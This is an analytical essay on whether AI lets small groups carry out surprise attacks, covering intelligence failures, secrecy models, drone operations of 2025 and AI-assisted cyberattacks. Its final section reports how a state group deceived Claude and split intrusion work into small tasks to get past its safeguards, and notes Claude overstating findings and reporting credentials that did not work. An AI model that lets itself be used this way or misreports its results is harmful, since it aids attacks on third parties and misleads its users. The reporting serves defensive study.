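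Israel failed to anticipate the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023 mostly because officials did not believe the evidence they had. In November 2023, The New York Times reported that Israeli intelligence had obtained a Hamas battle plan more than a year before the attack, which followed it closely. In July 2023, an analyst warned that a Hamas training exercise matched the plan. An officer in the division that guarded the Gaza border replied that the scenario was imaginary. Senior officials thought that Hamas did not want a major war and could not carry out an attack on that scale. Officers noticed and discussed unusual signs the night before the attack, but left the border thinly defended.

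Hamas killed about 1,200 people by sending thousands of fighters across the border, so the attack is not evidence that small groups are especially good at surprise. It does suggest that collecting more information may not help when officials have already decided that an attack is unlikely. A warning about a small group could be even harder to believe. Israeli officers doubted a plan by an organisation with thousands of armed men, and a report that five people with AI systems intended to disable an air force would seem much less plausible.

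### Attacks that were stopped

Famous disasters make warning seem to fail more often than it does. The U.S. Army War College, introducing a discussion with Betts, notes that successes such as thwarted attacks are far more numerous than failures but attract less attention. Erik Dahl, a former naval intelligence officer, compared successes and failures in *Intelligence and Surprise Attack* (2013) and found that prevention usually takes precise intelligence about a particular attack and leaders who are willing to listen. General warnings that an enemy is dangerous rarely lead to the right action.

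Dahl contrasts Pearl Harbor with the Battle of Midway, six months later. American codebreakers worked out where the Japanese fleet would attack and roughly when, and Admiral Chester Nimitz trusted them enough to send his aircraft carriers to lie in wait. For terrorist plots, Dahl found that the precise information came largely from ordinary police work, informants and tips from the public.

The plot against Fort Dix, an army base in New Jersey, is a good example. In January 2006 a group of men filmed themselves practising with firearms. They took the tape to a shop to be copied, and a clerk reported it. By August an FBI informant had become close enough to one of the men to go with him to look at the base. The FBI arrested the group in May 2007, sixteen months after the firearms practice. The police had taken the clerk's report seriously, and the informant had time to win the plotters' trust.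 A plan that took three months would have been over before the informant's trip to the base.

### Why people are the main source of leaks

Most of the plots that came to light were discovered through people. A member of a group may boast, panic, change his mind or try to recruit the wrong person, as the French extremist did when he approached a Ukrainian serviceman for weapons. A larger group also needs more coordination and has more pairs of members who can fall out or be overheard. Five people can form 10 pairs, and 100 people can form 4,950.

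Even people who plot alone often tell someone, but a warning does not always stop them from trying. Paul Gill, John Horgan and Paige Deckert studied 119 lone-actor terrorists in a 2014 paper and found that nearly two-thirds had told friends or relatives about their intentions. In November 2009 the father of Umar Farouk Abdulmutallab reported his fears about his son to the American embassy in Nigeria. The embassy passed on the report, but officials did not stop Abdulmutallab from flying to Detroit on Christmas Day with a bomb in his underwear. The bomb failed to explode properly, and other passengers overpowered him.

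### Numbers, time and secrecy

A simple model shows how much the size of a group and the length of its preparations might matter. Suppose each person has the same chance, p, of giving the plan away in any month. If n people work on it for t months, the chance that it stays secret is:

(1 − p)^(n × t)

Suppose each person involved has a 1% chance of exposing the plan each month. A plan involving 100 people for 18 months, about as long as Ukraine spent preparing Operation Spider's Web, then has almost no chance of staying secret (0.99 to the power of 1,800). With five people over the same 18 months, the chance is about 40%. If they need only three months, it is about 86%.

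If there is also a 5% chance each month that somebody notices a suspicious purchase or movement, the chance that five people keep their plan secret falls to about 16% over 18 months and 74% over three months. The table also shows the chances if people are ten times better at keeping secrets.

| Group | p = 1%, people only | p = 1%, plus 5% for traces | p = 0.1%, people only | p = 0.1%, plus 5% for traces |
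|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 people, 18 months | Almost 0% | Almost 0% | 17% | 7% |
| 5 people, 18 months | 40% | 16% | 91% | 36% |
| 5 people, 3 months | 86% | 74% | 99% | 84% |

For a disciplined group of five, preparation time affects the risk of detection more than any other factor in the table. Its members rarely reveal the plan, so the main risk to the group is that an outsider notices a purchase or movement, and each extra month gives outsiders another chance to notice.

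The percentages are illustrations, because nobody has measured p for this kind of group. The model also makes several assumptions that are wrong in ways that matter:

- It treats all groups as equally careful. Suppose instead that half never leak and the other half have a p of 2%. The average is still 1%, but five people now have about a 58% chance of keeping a plan secret for 18 months, not 40%. Nearly all the plans that survive belong to the careful groups.
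- It treats each month as equally risky. Risk probably rises towards the end, when a group gathers materials and moves into position. A leak on the last day may also come too late to help.
- It gives large and small groups the same 5% chance of leaving a noticeable trace. A hundred people would probably buy more and move around more than five.
- It assumes that every leak leads to discovery. If only half the leaks and traces led anyone to act, five people working for 18 months would have about a 40% chance of success in staying hidden, up from 16%.

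The Abdulmutallab plot and the Hamas plan illustrate the last of these errors. Both would count as discovered in this model, but neither discovery prevented the attack.

### What the record suggests about the numbers

*On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs* (Grimes, 2016) uses a similar model to show why enormous conspiracies, such as a faked Moon landing, are implausible. It estimates each person's chance of leaking in a given year from three real cases: the US National Security Agency's internet surveillance, the Tuskegee study that left Black men's syphilis untreated, and faulty forensic work at the FBI. The estimates range from about 4 in a million to 250 in a million. A rate of 1% a month is nearly 500 times the highest of these.

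At Grimes's highest leak rate, 100 people would have about a 96% chance of keeping a secret for 18 months. Cutting the group to five would raise that chance only slightly.

There are good reasons to think Grimes's figures are too low for a group planning an attack. He deliberately chose assumptions that favoured the conspirators, such as counting all 30,000 NSA employees as knowing about the surveillance. The staff of these organisations were also doing their jobs, often with official approval, and no police force was trying to infiltrate them. His model also leaves out discovery by outsiders. But he acknowledges that his leak rates could be too high because he drew his cases from conspiracies that came to light. He later corrected an error in how the model handles a changing number of conspirators, but the correction does not affect groups of constant size.

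The 1% figure can't be right for every organisation either. At that rate the Soviet biological weapons programme, with its thousands of staff, would have leaked almost at once. A state can vet its people, restrict what each of them knows and punish anyone who talks. Staying small therefore helps secrecy most in groups that can't do these things, such as a sect, and may help a covert state unit less.

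American terrorism cases offer a closer comparison. In *Estimating the Duration of Jihadi Terror Plots in the United States* (2012), the Yale operations researcher Edward Kaplan studied 35 jihadi plots that ended between September 2001 and June 2011. Arrests ended 28, and the other seven ended in attacks or attempted attacks. He used court records to estimate when the plots began. The average plot lasted 270 days, and he estimated that 95% lasted between 33 and 750 days.

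With 28 arrests across 35 plots that lasted about nine months on average, the chance of arrest was roughly 9% per plot per month. For five people, the model gives almost 10% when p is 1% and the chance of a noticeable trace is 5%, so the assumed figures are plausible for that period. They may not apply to abler attackers, since many of these plotters were amateurs and an informant played a large part in some of the plots. The police also often knew about a plot well before they made an arrest, and the data omit plots that people quietly abandoned.

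Kaplan lists the main people convicted for the 30 plots he could date. Nine entries name more than one person, and all nine of those plots ended in arrest. Of the 21 plots with only one person named, five reached an attack or attempt, including the Fort Hood shooting and the failed Times Square bomb. This would fit with lone plotters being harder to catch, but with so few cases it could easily be chance. The list also leaves out some accomplices.

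### How many plots investigators can find

Leak models largely leave out the people looking for plots. *Terror Queues* (Kaplan, 2010) describes their search with mathematics more often used for call centres. Plots are like callers waiting for service, and undercover officers are like the staff who answer. Unlike call-centre staff, the officers can't see who is waiting, so they have to find each plot first. While they are dealing with one, they can't look for others.

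In the model, the number of plots found each year is:

d × X × (f − Y)

Here X is the number of undetected plots, f is the number of officers, and Y is the number of officers who are already busy. The detection rate, d, measures how quickly each free officer finds any given plot. A plot that stays undetected eventually becomes an attack. Kaplan assumes that officers always stop a plot once they have found it, so his model covers the collection of intelligence but not the failure to believe it.

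One of his invented examples has 100 new plots a year, which take an average of a year to prepare. Each of the 30 officers needs three months to deal with a plot. With a detection rate of 0.1, the officers stop 60% of the plots. On average, 40 plots are undetected at any moment and half the officers are busy.

If preparation takes three months instead of a year and nothing else changes, solving Kaplan's equations again shows that the officers stop only about 35% of the plots and that attacks rise from 40 to 65 a year. Yet the number of undetected plots at any moment falls from 40 to about 16, because each is over sooner, and fewer officers are busy. An agency that judged the threat by its workload could conclude that the threat was shrinking while attacks became more common.

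False leads make the shortage of officers worse. Kaplan illustrates this with suicide bombings in Israel between 2000 and 2007, when the security services stopped an average of about 66 a year, or 78%, and attackers carried out the other 19. The number of Israeli undercover teams is secret, so he assumes that there were 50, and that one in ten of the plots they broke up was real. On these assumptions, about 37 teams are following false leads at any time, four are following real plots, and nine are free to look for new ones. Without false leads, the same teams would stop about 95% of the bombings.

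### The base-rate problem

Software can check every user of an AI service, which investigators are too few to do, but plotters are so rare that even an accurate detector would flag mostly innocent people. Suppose 100 million people use a service and ten of them are planning an attack. A detector that catches 99% of plotters and wrongly flags only 0.1% of everyone else would flag about 100,000 innocent people and probably all ten plotters. The chance that any flagged person is a plotter would be about 1 in 10,000.

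If an investigator needed one day to clear each person, the false alarms would keep more than 400 investigators busy for a year. Raising the detector's success rate from 99% to 100% would hardly change that workload, because the false alarms all come from the other 100 million users. The detector would have to wrongly flag only about one innocent person in ten million for false alarms to be as few as true ones.

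A second check that uses different information can greatly reduce false alarms. If it were as accurate as the first and its errors were fully independent, it would cut the 100,000 false alarms to about 100 and still catch nearly all the plotters. In practice the errors would overlap. For example, both checks might flag a novelist writing about terrorism or a toxicology student.

The low base rate is one reason a tip from a worried relative can be much more useful than an automatic alert. The relative starts with one person and knows what is normal for them, while the automatic system has to search through 100 million strangers. Tips can still be wrong. The base rate also helps explain why officials disbelieve warnings. If nearly every alarm they have seen was false, doubting the next one is reasonable and usually correct.

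### What AI does for each side

AI could shorten the work as well as advise a plotter without involving another person. Kempkey and colleagues think that AI agents could cut some tasks from weeks to hours and complete work from start to finish, so that specialists no longer have to hand it to one another. In the leak model, this would reduce both the people and the months needed. Suppose each person has a 1% chance of leaking the plan each month, and the work has a 5% chance each month of leaving a noticeable trace. A plan that needed 20 people for a year would have about a 5% chance of staying secret. If AI let five people do it in three months, the chance would be 74%.

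That is a best case for the attackers, because it assumes that AI speeds up the entire plan. AI does little to replace the people who obtain materials and handle equipment, and their work produces many of the signs that outsiders can notice. Kempkey and colleagues write that AI agents cannot yet get past the screening of chemical purchases or place a device inside a secure building. If the physical work still takes a year, five people have about a 30% chance of staying hidden, however quickly they finish the planning.

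Confidants can help a plotter, but some object, lose their nerve or tell somebody. When a plotter confides in a chatbot instead, there is one fewer person who might stop the attack.

AI can also create evidence, because a conversation with a commercial chatbot can leave a written record of what somebody was planning, whereas one between friends may leave no trace. After the Cybertruck explosion in Las Vegas in January 2025, police found that the driver, who had died, had asked ChatGPT about explosives. The record helped explain the attack but came too late to prevent it. A company has to notice such a conversation among millions of others, which raises the base-rate problem again, and it has no record when somebody runs an open-weight model privately.

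Defenders can use AI to translate messages, search old files and compare more reports than any analyst would have time to read. In Kaplan's invented example, officers facing three-month plots would have to become four times as good at finding them to get back to stopping 60% of them. AI might provide some of that improvement by finding more leads, and it could free up officers' time by ruling out false ones sooner. Nobody seems to have published measurements of either effect on real plots.

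Analysts with such tools in 2001 might have connected the Phoenix memo with Moussaoui's arrest if their agencies had let the software search both sets of files. The Israelis needed less of this help in 2023, because one of their analysts had already connected the warning signs and told her superiors.

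## Surprise attacks with hidden drones

A group that stays hidden until the last moment still has to do serious damage before the defender recovers. In June 2025, two states attempted this with small drones they had smuggled into enemy territory. Ukraine attacked Russia's strategic bombers on 1 June, and Israel used hidden drones to open an air campaign against Iran on 13 June. Both attacks took the defender by surprise. Whether a small group could do the same depends on how much of the result came from the drones and how much from the states behind them.

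### Relative superiority

Attackers usually need more troops than defenders, because defenders can prepare their positions and wait. Yet in May 1940, 69 German commandos landed on the Belgian fort of Eben Emael and defeated a garrison of 650. In *Spec Ops*, the American admiral William McRaven explains this and seven other raids with the idea of relative superiority, a decisive advantage that an attacking force, usually the smaller one, gains over a larger or well-defended enemy. At Eben Emael the Germans gained it within five minutes, although the Belgians fought on for another day.

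A garrison's size matters only if its soldiers are in the right place and know what is happening. In the first minutes of a surprise attack, most of them aren't ready, so the attackers may outnumber the few defenders they meet. After that, the defenders work out where the attackers are and call for help. A small force can't replace its losses, so it has to finish quickly or bring in a larger force. German commandos who landed at Mussolini's mountain prison in 1943 seized him within four minutes, but they still had to get him off the mountain, and McRaven notes that conventional troops reinforced them while they did so.

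In 1942, the British filled an old destroyer with explosives and rammed it into a dry dock that the Germans were using in the French port of Saint-Nazaire. McRaven puts the turning point before the fighting started, when the ship reached the outer harbour two miles away, because the Germans could no longer stop it after that. The explosion put the dock out of use for the rest of the war. But the Germans killed or captured more than half of the roughly 600 raiders, who could not hold the port against a garrison that was now fully alert.

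An attack drone doesn't have to return, so its operators need the upper hand for only the few minutes between launch and impact. CSIS's *Ungentlemanly Robots*, which applies McRaven's idea of relative superiority to both operations of June 2025, argues that hiding drones near their targets shortens the time an attacker needs to gain it. This is true of the attack itself, but McRaven also describes an "area of vulnerability", which a Small Wars Journal review of his book explains as the period of greatest exposure before the attackers gain the upper hand. If this period starts when the first drone crosses the border, hiding drones makes it much longer, because somebody has to store and look after them for weeks or months.

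We can't use McRaven's cases to estimate how often small forces succeed, because he chose eight famous raids, most of which worked. He also says the raiders had "virtually unlimited resources and national-level intelligence". A raid can also go almost perfectly and have no strategic effect. In 1970 American troops raided the Son Tay prison camp in North Vietnam and freed nobody, because the North Vietnamese had already moved the prisoners.

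### Ukraine's attack on the bombers

The Security Service of Ukraine (SBU) spent about 18 months preparing Operation Spider's Web. According to CSIS's *How Ukraine's Operation "Spider's Web" Redefines Asymmetric Warfare*, the SBU smuggled around 150 small drones into Russia and hid them in wooden cabins on cargo trucks. Russian drivers, who apparently didn't know what they were carrying, drove the cabins to places near air bases. On 1 June, after the people it had sent into Russia had left, the SBU opened the cabin roofs by remote control, and operators outside Russia flew 117 drones at the parked aircraft.

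The bases ranged from Dyagilevo, about 470 km from the Ukrainian border, to Belaya in Siberia, more than 4,000 km away. Many accounts list only four because the drones never reached the fifth, Ukrainka, in the Amur region of the Russian Far East. Radio Svoboda's *Далекобійники і операція СБУ «Павутина»* reports that the cargo of the truck heading there caught fire on the road near the base, and that the driver, Vasily Pytikov, died in an explosion as he tried to put out the flames. A similar fire a few days earlier might have led the police to the drones and ended the operation.

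### How many aircraft Ukraine hit

The SBU claimed to have hit 41 aircraft, including 34% of the bombers Russia uses to launch cruise missiles, and put the damage at about $7 billion. Censor.NET's *Anniversary of the "Spider’s Web" special operation* (2026) reports that the SBU was still giving these totals a year later. Independent counts are much lower. bne IntelliNews' *Ukraine’s Operation Spiderweb destroyed fewer Russian bombers than claimed* (2025) cites two US officials who told Reuters that Ukraine had hit about 20 aircraft and destroyed 10 or 11. The Insider's *Operation Spiderweb* used satellite images and drone footage. In *Walking Into Spiderwebs* (2025), the computer security researcher Nicholas Weaver gave a minimum of eight Tu-95 bombers, four Tu-22M3 bombers and one transport aircraft.

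| Source of the count | Aircraft hit | Aircraft destroyed |
|---|---|---|
| SBU | 41 | No separate figure |
| US officials | About 20 | 10 or 11 |
| The Insider | Up to 23 | 15 |
| Weaver | At least 13 | No separate figure |

Some of the disagreement comes from the evidence people used. Drone video can show that a drone reached an aircraft, but usually not whether mechanics could repair the aircraft afterwards. Satellite images show burnt-out wrecks but can miss smaller damage. This explains why counts of hits are higher than counts of losses, but not why the SBU counted almost twice as many hits as anybody else.

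Russian investigators put the cost to the Defence Ministry at 2 billion roubles (about $24 million), according to The Insider's *Court frees drivers whose trucks were used in Ukraine’s Operation Spiderweb* (2026). Ukraine's figure is nearly 300 times as high. Ukraine had an obvious reason to exaggerate the damage, and Russia had one to understate it.

The independent counts are more reliable. By Weaver's count, Russia had about 50 bombers of each of the two types, so the 12 hits he confirmed are about 12% of them. That is much less than a third, but still remarkable for drones that CSIS estimates cost $600 to $1,000 each. At that price, all 117 drones cost less than $120,000, not counting the trucks and a year and a half of work by an intelligence service, which presumably cost far more. Russia can't replace its losses, because it stopped making both bombers in the early 1990s.

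### The people and the AI behind it

The SBU has not said how many people worked on Spider's Web. On the evening of the attack, President Volodymyr Zelensky said that 117 drones and a corresponding number of operators had taken part. Taken literally, that means over a hundred pilots, not counting anyone who planned the operation, smuggled the drones or prepared them. Zelensky and the SBU's chief, Vasyl Maliuk, were reportedly closely involved. So the whole operation was probably too large to count as a small-group attack, though the team inside Russia may have been tiny. Russian investigators accuse a married couple and a third person of working there for the SBU.

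The drivers did some of the work without joining the conspiracy. Some worked for a business that one of the accused had registered, and others treated him as an ordinary customer. Mediazona's *Free but not quite yet* (2026) reports that four of them spent a year and four months in detention before a Moscow court released them in September 2026. Prosecutors had conceded that there was too little evidence against them. People who know nothing can't betray a plan, so the drivers would not count as conspirators in the leak model, but any of them could have ended the operation by looking closely at the cargo.

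AI seems to have contributed little to the attack. Chatham House's *Ukraine’s Operation Spider’s Web is a game-changer for modern drone warfare* (2025) cites reports that Ukraine used old Russian aircraft in museums to train software that would help the drones hit weak spots. CSIS thinks such software likely helped the pilots aim, but notes that nobody has publicly confirmed that any drone attacked by itself. Weaver found no support for claims that the drones were fully autonomous. In the published footage they fly slowly and take off at intervals, as he would expect if people were steering them over a slow connection, whereas an autonomous swarm could have taken off all at once.

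Michael Horowitz, in *Ukraine's Operation Spider's Web Shows Future of Drone Warfare*, adds that AI in such drones often means simple algorithms trained on narrow datasets, rather than large language models. There is no sign that AI planned the routes, ran the front business or replaced the SBU's staff. Spider's Web is therefore weak evidence for the first premise, that AI lets a few people do the work of many, and much better evidence that a competent organisation can use cheap drones to destroy expensive aircraft.

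### What happened to Russia's bombers

Russia's bombers were firing cruise missiles at Ukraine again within a week of the attack, but the longer-term effect was larger. The Insider's *Less than half of Russia’s prewar fleet of Tu-95MS strategic bombers remains* (2026) reports an analysis by AviVector, a Ukrainian project that studies satellite images. It found that Russia had 55 Tu-95MS bombers when it invaded Ukraine in February 2022 and only 24 operational ones by 19 October 2026.

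Spider's Web accounts for only part of this decline. AviVector found that the operation destroyed seven Tu-95MS and damaged another, about a quarter of the 31 that no longer fly. Ukraine destroyed two more in the summer of 2026, and one crashed on a training flight. Most of the others remain at Russian bases, inactive or withdrawn from service, and some may fly again.

The attack may also have helped wear out those aircraft. Russia had begun moving its bombers away from Ukraine after drones hit Engels, one of their main bases, in December 2022. Spider's Web made it move nearly all the serviceable Tu-95MS to a single base some 6,000 km from the Ukrainian border. Before each attack on Ukraine, these bombers, which are more than 30 years old, must now fly thousands of kilometres to a base in the north-west. Nobody outside Russia can say how many of the inactive bombers are out of service because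 of this extra flying.

Russia moved its bombers to Ukrainka, the base Pytikov's truck never reached because its cargo caught fire. Without that fire, Russia might have had no obvious refuge for them. Ukrainka now holds 22 of the 24 working aircraft, so one more successful attack there could do more damage than the first attack did.

Spider's Web had a strategic effect because it made Russia's bomber attacks slower and costlier. But it did not stop them, and Russia could also launch missiles from the ground and from ships. Horowitz wrote at the time that the attack would not change the balance of forces on the front lines, and the war was still going on in the autumn of 2026. The bombers also carry part of Russia's nuclear arsenal, but most of it is on land-based missiles and submarines, which the drones did not hit.

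Besides the damage to the air force, Weaver describes reports of huge traffic jams as Russian police inspected trucks for hidden drones. Russian ports alone handle the equivalent of more than six million standard containers a year, far more than anyone could search properly. A small group could probably cause such disruption more easily than destroy a bomber fleet, because the fear of another attack is enough to cause it.

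### Israel's hidden drones in Iran

In Operation Rising Lion, Israel used hidden drones to open a larger air attack on Iran. Israeli commandos had reportedly placed the drones inside the country months earlier. Just after midnight on 13 June 2025, the drones attacked air-defence radars and communications. Minutes later, more than 200 Israeli aircraft began striking over 100 nuclear and military targets. The strikes killed several of Iran's senior commanders.

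The surprise worked well at first. *Ungentlemanly Robots* notes that Iran initially replied with only about 100 drones, compared with more than 200 drones and missiles fired at Israel in April 2024. But the article appeared before the fighting ended. Iran had lost many of its commanders and much of its air defence, but in less than a day it had recovered enough to hit back. By the evening of 13 June it was firing ballistic missiles at Israeli cities, and it fired more than 500 before a ceasefire on 24 June.

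Without the aircraft, the hidden drones would have achieved little. They could damage radars and launchers on the surface but not underground nuclear facilities, and Iran would have started to repair or replace what they hit. They were useful because the air force arrived before Iran could recover. In McRaven's terms, the drones won relative superiority and the aircraft exploited it. Israel's air force is one of the strongest in the region and would probably have got through Iran's air defences without the drones, though it might have lost aircraft or taken longer.

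Israel's drones prepared the way for further strikes. *Ungentlemanly Robots* suggests that the drones in Ukraine's operation, Spider's Web, did the same, but Ukraine had no fleet of aircraft waiting to follow them into Siberia. Spider's Web therefore comes closer to showing what hidden drones can do on their own. They can destroy whatever is parked in the open on the day of the attack, but the victim then moves what is left.

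Even Israel's combination of drones and air power did not settle the conflict, and in late February 2026 Israel and the United States attacked Iran again. Iran's response was the closest parallel in 2026 to Ukraine's attack on parked aircraft, although Iran used its missiles and drones openly. According to IBTimes UK's *How Did Iran Hit 20 US Bases and Destroy Dozens of Jets*, BBC Verify found that Iran had struck at least 20 US bases and destroyed or damaged dozens of aircraft. The Washington Post separately reviewed satellite images and warned that its count of the damage was only partial (Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026).

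No hidden-drone operation on the scale of Spider's Web or Rising Lion seems to have become public in 2026. Iran's strikes show that a state with a large arsenal can destroy aircraft on the ground without smuggling anything across a border. A small group has no such arsenal, so it depends much more on surprise.

### A faster attack by fewer people

In *Ukraine Just Demonstrated What AGI War Could Look Like*, the Cambridge researcher Harry Law asks what an operation like Spider's Web would look like with artificial general intelligence. He thinks AI could help with logistics, deception and coordination by planning the transport, producing the paperwork for front companies and steering all the drones as a single swarm. The outcomes he considers range from such attacks happening slightly faster, at best, to a handful of people carrying one out "orders of magnitude faster", at worst.

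Law concedes several limits. People would still have to do delicate assembly work by hand unless they had a specially built factory. Drones, batteries and explosives deteriorate in storage, so caretakers would have to visit them without attracting attention. Somebody might also have to install communications equipment near the target. These concessions weaken his conclusion that the hardware is ready and only the software is missing, because they all involve physical work that software can't do.

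Physical tasks also limit how much AI could speed up the operation. Suppose that 6 of Ukraine's 18 months went on physical work that AI cannot speed up. Even if AI did everything else instantly, the operation would be only three times faster. A tenfold speedup would require finishing the physical work in less than two months, and a hundredfold speedup, which is what "orders of magnitude" implies, would require finishing it in five or six days. The drivers set out from Chelyabinsk, in the Urals, and one of them was heading for the Far East, so driving alone could have taken that long.

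Autonomous drones could reduce the number of people needed for this kind of attack more than the time needed. If Zelensky's figure is right, pilots were probably the largest group in the operation. Weaver thought in 2025 that hardware like Ukraine's should already be capable of full autonomy, so the next such attack could do without pilots. Perhaps a few dozen people could then obtain, assemble, move and look after the drones for an attack on five bases. They would still need good intelligence about the targets, which the SBU had and most groups don't.

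A handful of people would more realistically attack one base. The seven Tu-95MS that Ukraine destroyed were at two of the five bases, four at Olenya and three at Belaya. A group that had picked one of the five at random would have had a 40% chance of destroying any, and would have destroyed four at most, or 7% of the original fleet. It could not then have attacked another base, because Russia would have been watching for trucks. Ukraine therefore had to attack all five bases at once, which is why the operation needed so many people.

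One man attacked one of these bases, Dyagilevo airfield. The Insider's *FSB opens treason case against Ruslan Sidiki* (2026) reports that Sidiki, a Russian and Italian citizen, is serving a 29-year sentence for that attack and for bombing a railway. AviVector's list of lost and damaged Tu-95MS includes none from his attack. The difference between his result and Ukraine's is what we would expect if scale and state support still matter a great deal, though a single case proves little.

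### How many drones one person can direct

Drones reduce the number of people an attack needs only if each person can direct several of them. This was rare in Ukraine for a long time. CNAS (2024), a report by the Center for a New American Security, found that people still piloted most Russian and Ukrainian drones, which generally did not work together in networks. Each pilot flew one drone, often with colleagues who navigated or prepared the next drone.

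The Wall Street Journal reported in September 2025 that a Ukrainian unit had begun to use software from the company Swarmer that lets drones decide among themselves when to strike. The unit usually sent out three drones together, though other units had used as many as eight. Three people operated the three drones, a job that would otherwise have taken nine. No later figure from combat seems to be public, and larger swarms in tests or demonstrations do not show what works against an enemy who is jamming the signals.

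With three people for every three drones, 117 drones would need 117 people, the same number as with one pilot per drone. They would need about 45 people if three were enough for every eight drones. That is close to the limit of a small group, and it doesn't include everyone who has to get the drones to the target.

Autonomy could change these numbers quickly. Software that finds a parked bomber in the last seconds of a flight could also let one person send a hundred drones and do nothing more. Such software finds large, distinctive objects that stay still most easily, and has much more difficulty with targets that move or hide.

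### Whom drone swarms favour

Horowitz calls the current period one of "precise mass", in which almost any state or militant group can afford large numbers of accurate strikes. Until recently, only the most advanced states could hit distant targets accurately, and each shot cost millions of dollars. Chatham House points out that versions of everything Ukraine used are available to other states and to non-state groups. On this view, drones help weaker forces against stronger ones, and will help them more as AI improves.

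Carnegie AI Safety's *LLM-Powered Drones Could Reverse the "Democratization of Warfare"* argues that AI could shift the advantage in drone warfare away from small groups and toward the United States and China. In its forecast, drones will eventually carry language models that can plan a whole mission, and one person will direct a swarm of them in ordinary language. A small model that runs on a drone is fairly cheap, so the main obstacle would be information about the battlefield rather than computing power. The United States and China collect this information with satellites, aircraft and intelligence agencies that nobody else can match. In 2024 the American military's Maven system was drawing on 179 live data feeds, and drones with access to that data would find targets that other drones would miss.

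This is a forecast about weapons that no military is known to use on a large scale, and it is plausible only for some targets. A group that wants to attack bombers at an air base doesn't need 179 feeds, because the bases are on public maps and commercial satellites photograph them. The mobile missile launchers and submarines behind a rival's second-strike capability are harder to find. If AI-piloted drones ever make it possible to find them, the largest militaries will probably be able to do it first.

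The war in Ukraine suggests that neither side keeps such an advantage for long. CNAS found that drones had not given Russia or Ukraine a decisive edge, partly because each quickly copied the other's innovations. Weaver adds that autonomous drones are better for defending territory than for taking it. They can destroy an invader's bombers and supplies, but taking territory also requires people to occupy it, and a small group has even fewer people for that than an army does.

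Calcara, Gilli and colleagues (2022) make the most careful case against a drone revolution. They describe air warfare as a contest between hiding and finding. Since the 1960s, missiles and radar have made it likely that each side can destroy whatever it can see, so aircraft and air defences both try to avoid detection while they look for targets. They argue that drones face the same contest as other aircraft, and that success depends on skilled people and a system of radars, jammers and communications.

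They tested this against three wars in which many observers had credited drones with a decisive role: Libya in 2019 and 2020, Syria from 2011 to 2021, and the war between Armenia and Azerbaijan over Nagorno-Karabakh in 2020. For each war, they examined whether drones could get past capable defences, make weak armies equal to strong ones, and make close combat unnecessary. They concluded that drones did none of these things by themselves. Drones were vulnerable to air defences and jamming, and they needed expensive support and trained crews.

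But Calcara and colleagues' findings about which drones get past air defences don't apply directly to Spider's Web. They studied drones weighing more than 600 kg, which fly for hours at medium altitude and which radar can often detect. Ukraine's drones were small enough for dozens to fit in a truck, and they took off so close to the aircraft they attacked that Russia's air defences had almost no time to react.

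Ukraine's attack fits the idea of a contest between hiding and finding fairly well. Ukraine hid its weapons among ordinary freight, where radar was useless and only a policeman, a customs officer or a driver could have found them. After the attack revealed this method, Russia began searching trucks and moved its bombers out of easy reach. The bombers now have to make longer flights, which wear out the aircraft, and Ukraine has to find another way to reach them.

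## Cyberattacks run by a few people with AI agents

Cyberattacks involve very little physical work, so an AI agent can in principle do nearly everything a hacker does. Ukraine's drone attack, by contrast, needed people to drive the drones across Russia, and better software would not have shortened the drive. If AI lets a few people cause quick and decisive damage, the evidence should appear first in cyberattacks.

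### The stages of an intrusion

An intrusion into a computer network usually starts with reconnaissance, when attackers choose a target and find out what machines and software it has. They look for a weakness, such as an old program with a known flaw, and use it to get in. Then they move from machine to machine, collecting passwords, until they reach the systems they want. There they copy information, lock it for ransom, or cause damage.

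Each stage of an attack used to require skilled people, who were scarce. Florian Roth, head of research at the security company Nextron Systems, argues in Help Net Security's *ARTEX, Cairn and friends* (2026) that skilled attackers therefore concentrated on valuable targets, while everyone else faced little more than automatic scanning. Agents can do this skilled work using cheap computing power, so an attacker can now examine a small firm's forgotten web pages as closely as a bank's.

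### The GTG-1002 espionage campaign

In September 2025 Anthropic discovered that hackers were using its model Claude to spy on organisations. According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), a Chinese state-sponsored group it calls GTG-1002 attacked about 30 targets, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed that the group got into a handful of them.

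The group split each attack into small jobs, gave them to several copies of Claude, and deceived the model about their purpose. Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80–90% of the tactical work. The people mostly made decisions:

| Stage | What Claude did | What people did |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing targets | Very little | Chose them |
| Reconnaissance | Mapped many networks at the same time | Almost nothing |
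| Breaking in | Found weaknesses and tested them | Approved the break-in |
| Moving through the network | Collected passwords and tried them | Approved access to the most sensitive systems |
| Taking information | Searched it and sorted it by value | Decided what to take |

People made these decisions quickly. In one example, Claude spent one to four hours finding and exploiting a weakness, and a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing its findings and approving the next step. If people did only 10–20% of the work, ten of them could do what would otherwise take 50 to 100 people.

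Claude also made mistakes that slowed the group down. Some passwords it reported finding didn't work, and it presented public information as important discoveries, so people had to check its results. Anthropic considers these errors an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

Several outside researchers were sceptical. Kevin Beaumont, a British security researcher, complained that Anthropic had published none of the technical traces that other defenders could use to look for the group. Dan Tentler, founder of the security company Phobos Group, told Ars Technica he didn't believe attackers could get so much more out of these models than everyone else. Anthropic first reported thousands of requests per second, then corrected this to thousands of requests, often several per second.

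Only Anthropic has the full records, so nobody else can check the 80–90% figure. The attackers were a well-resourced state group, and Anthropic thinks they passed their access to other teams afterwards. So even if the figure is right, the campaign is much better evidence of what AI does for covert state units than of what it does for amateurs.

### Tests on simulated networks

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models by having them attack simulated networks, known as cyber ranges. One of these, "The Last Ones", imitates a company network and has 32 steps, from reconnaissance to full control. AISI estimates that a human would need 20 hours to finish it. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that in April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish it, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. The model averaged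 22 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model.

A newer version finished the range in 6 of 10 attempts the following month, according to ARY News' *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*. With so few attempts, a difference of that size would appear by chance more than a third of the time if the two versions were equally good. Better evidence of progress comes from another range, "Cooling Tower", which simulates an industrial control system, the kind that runs machinery. The Decoder's *Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations* reports that the newer version was the first model to finish this range, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts.

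These ranges were easier to attack than real networks because the model already had access, nobody was defending the network, and setting off an alarm had no consequences. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks by itself, but could not say whether it would succeed against well-defended ones.

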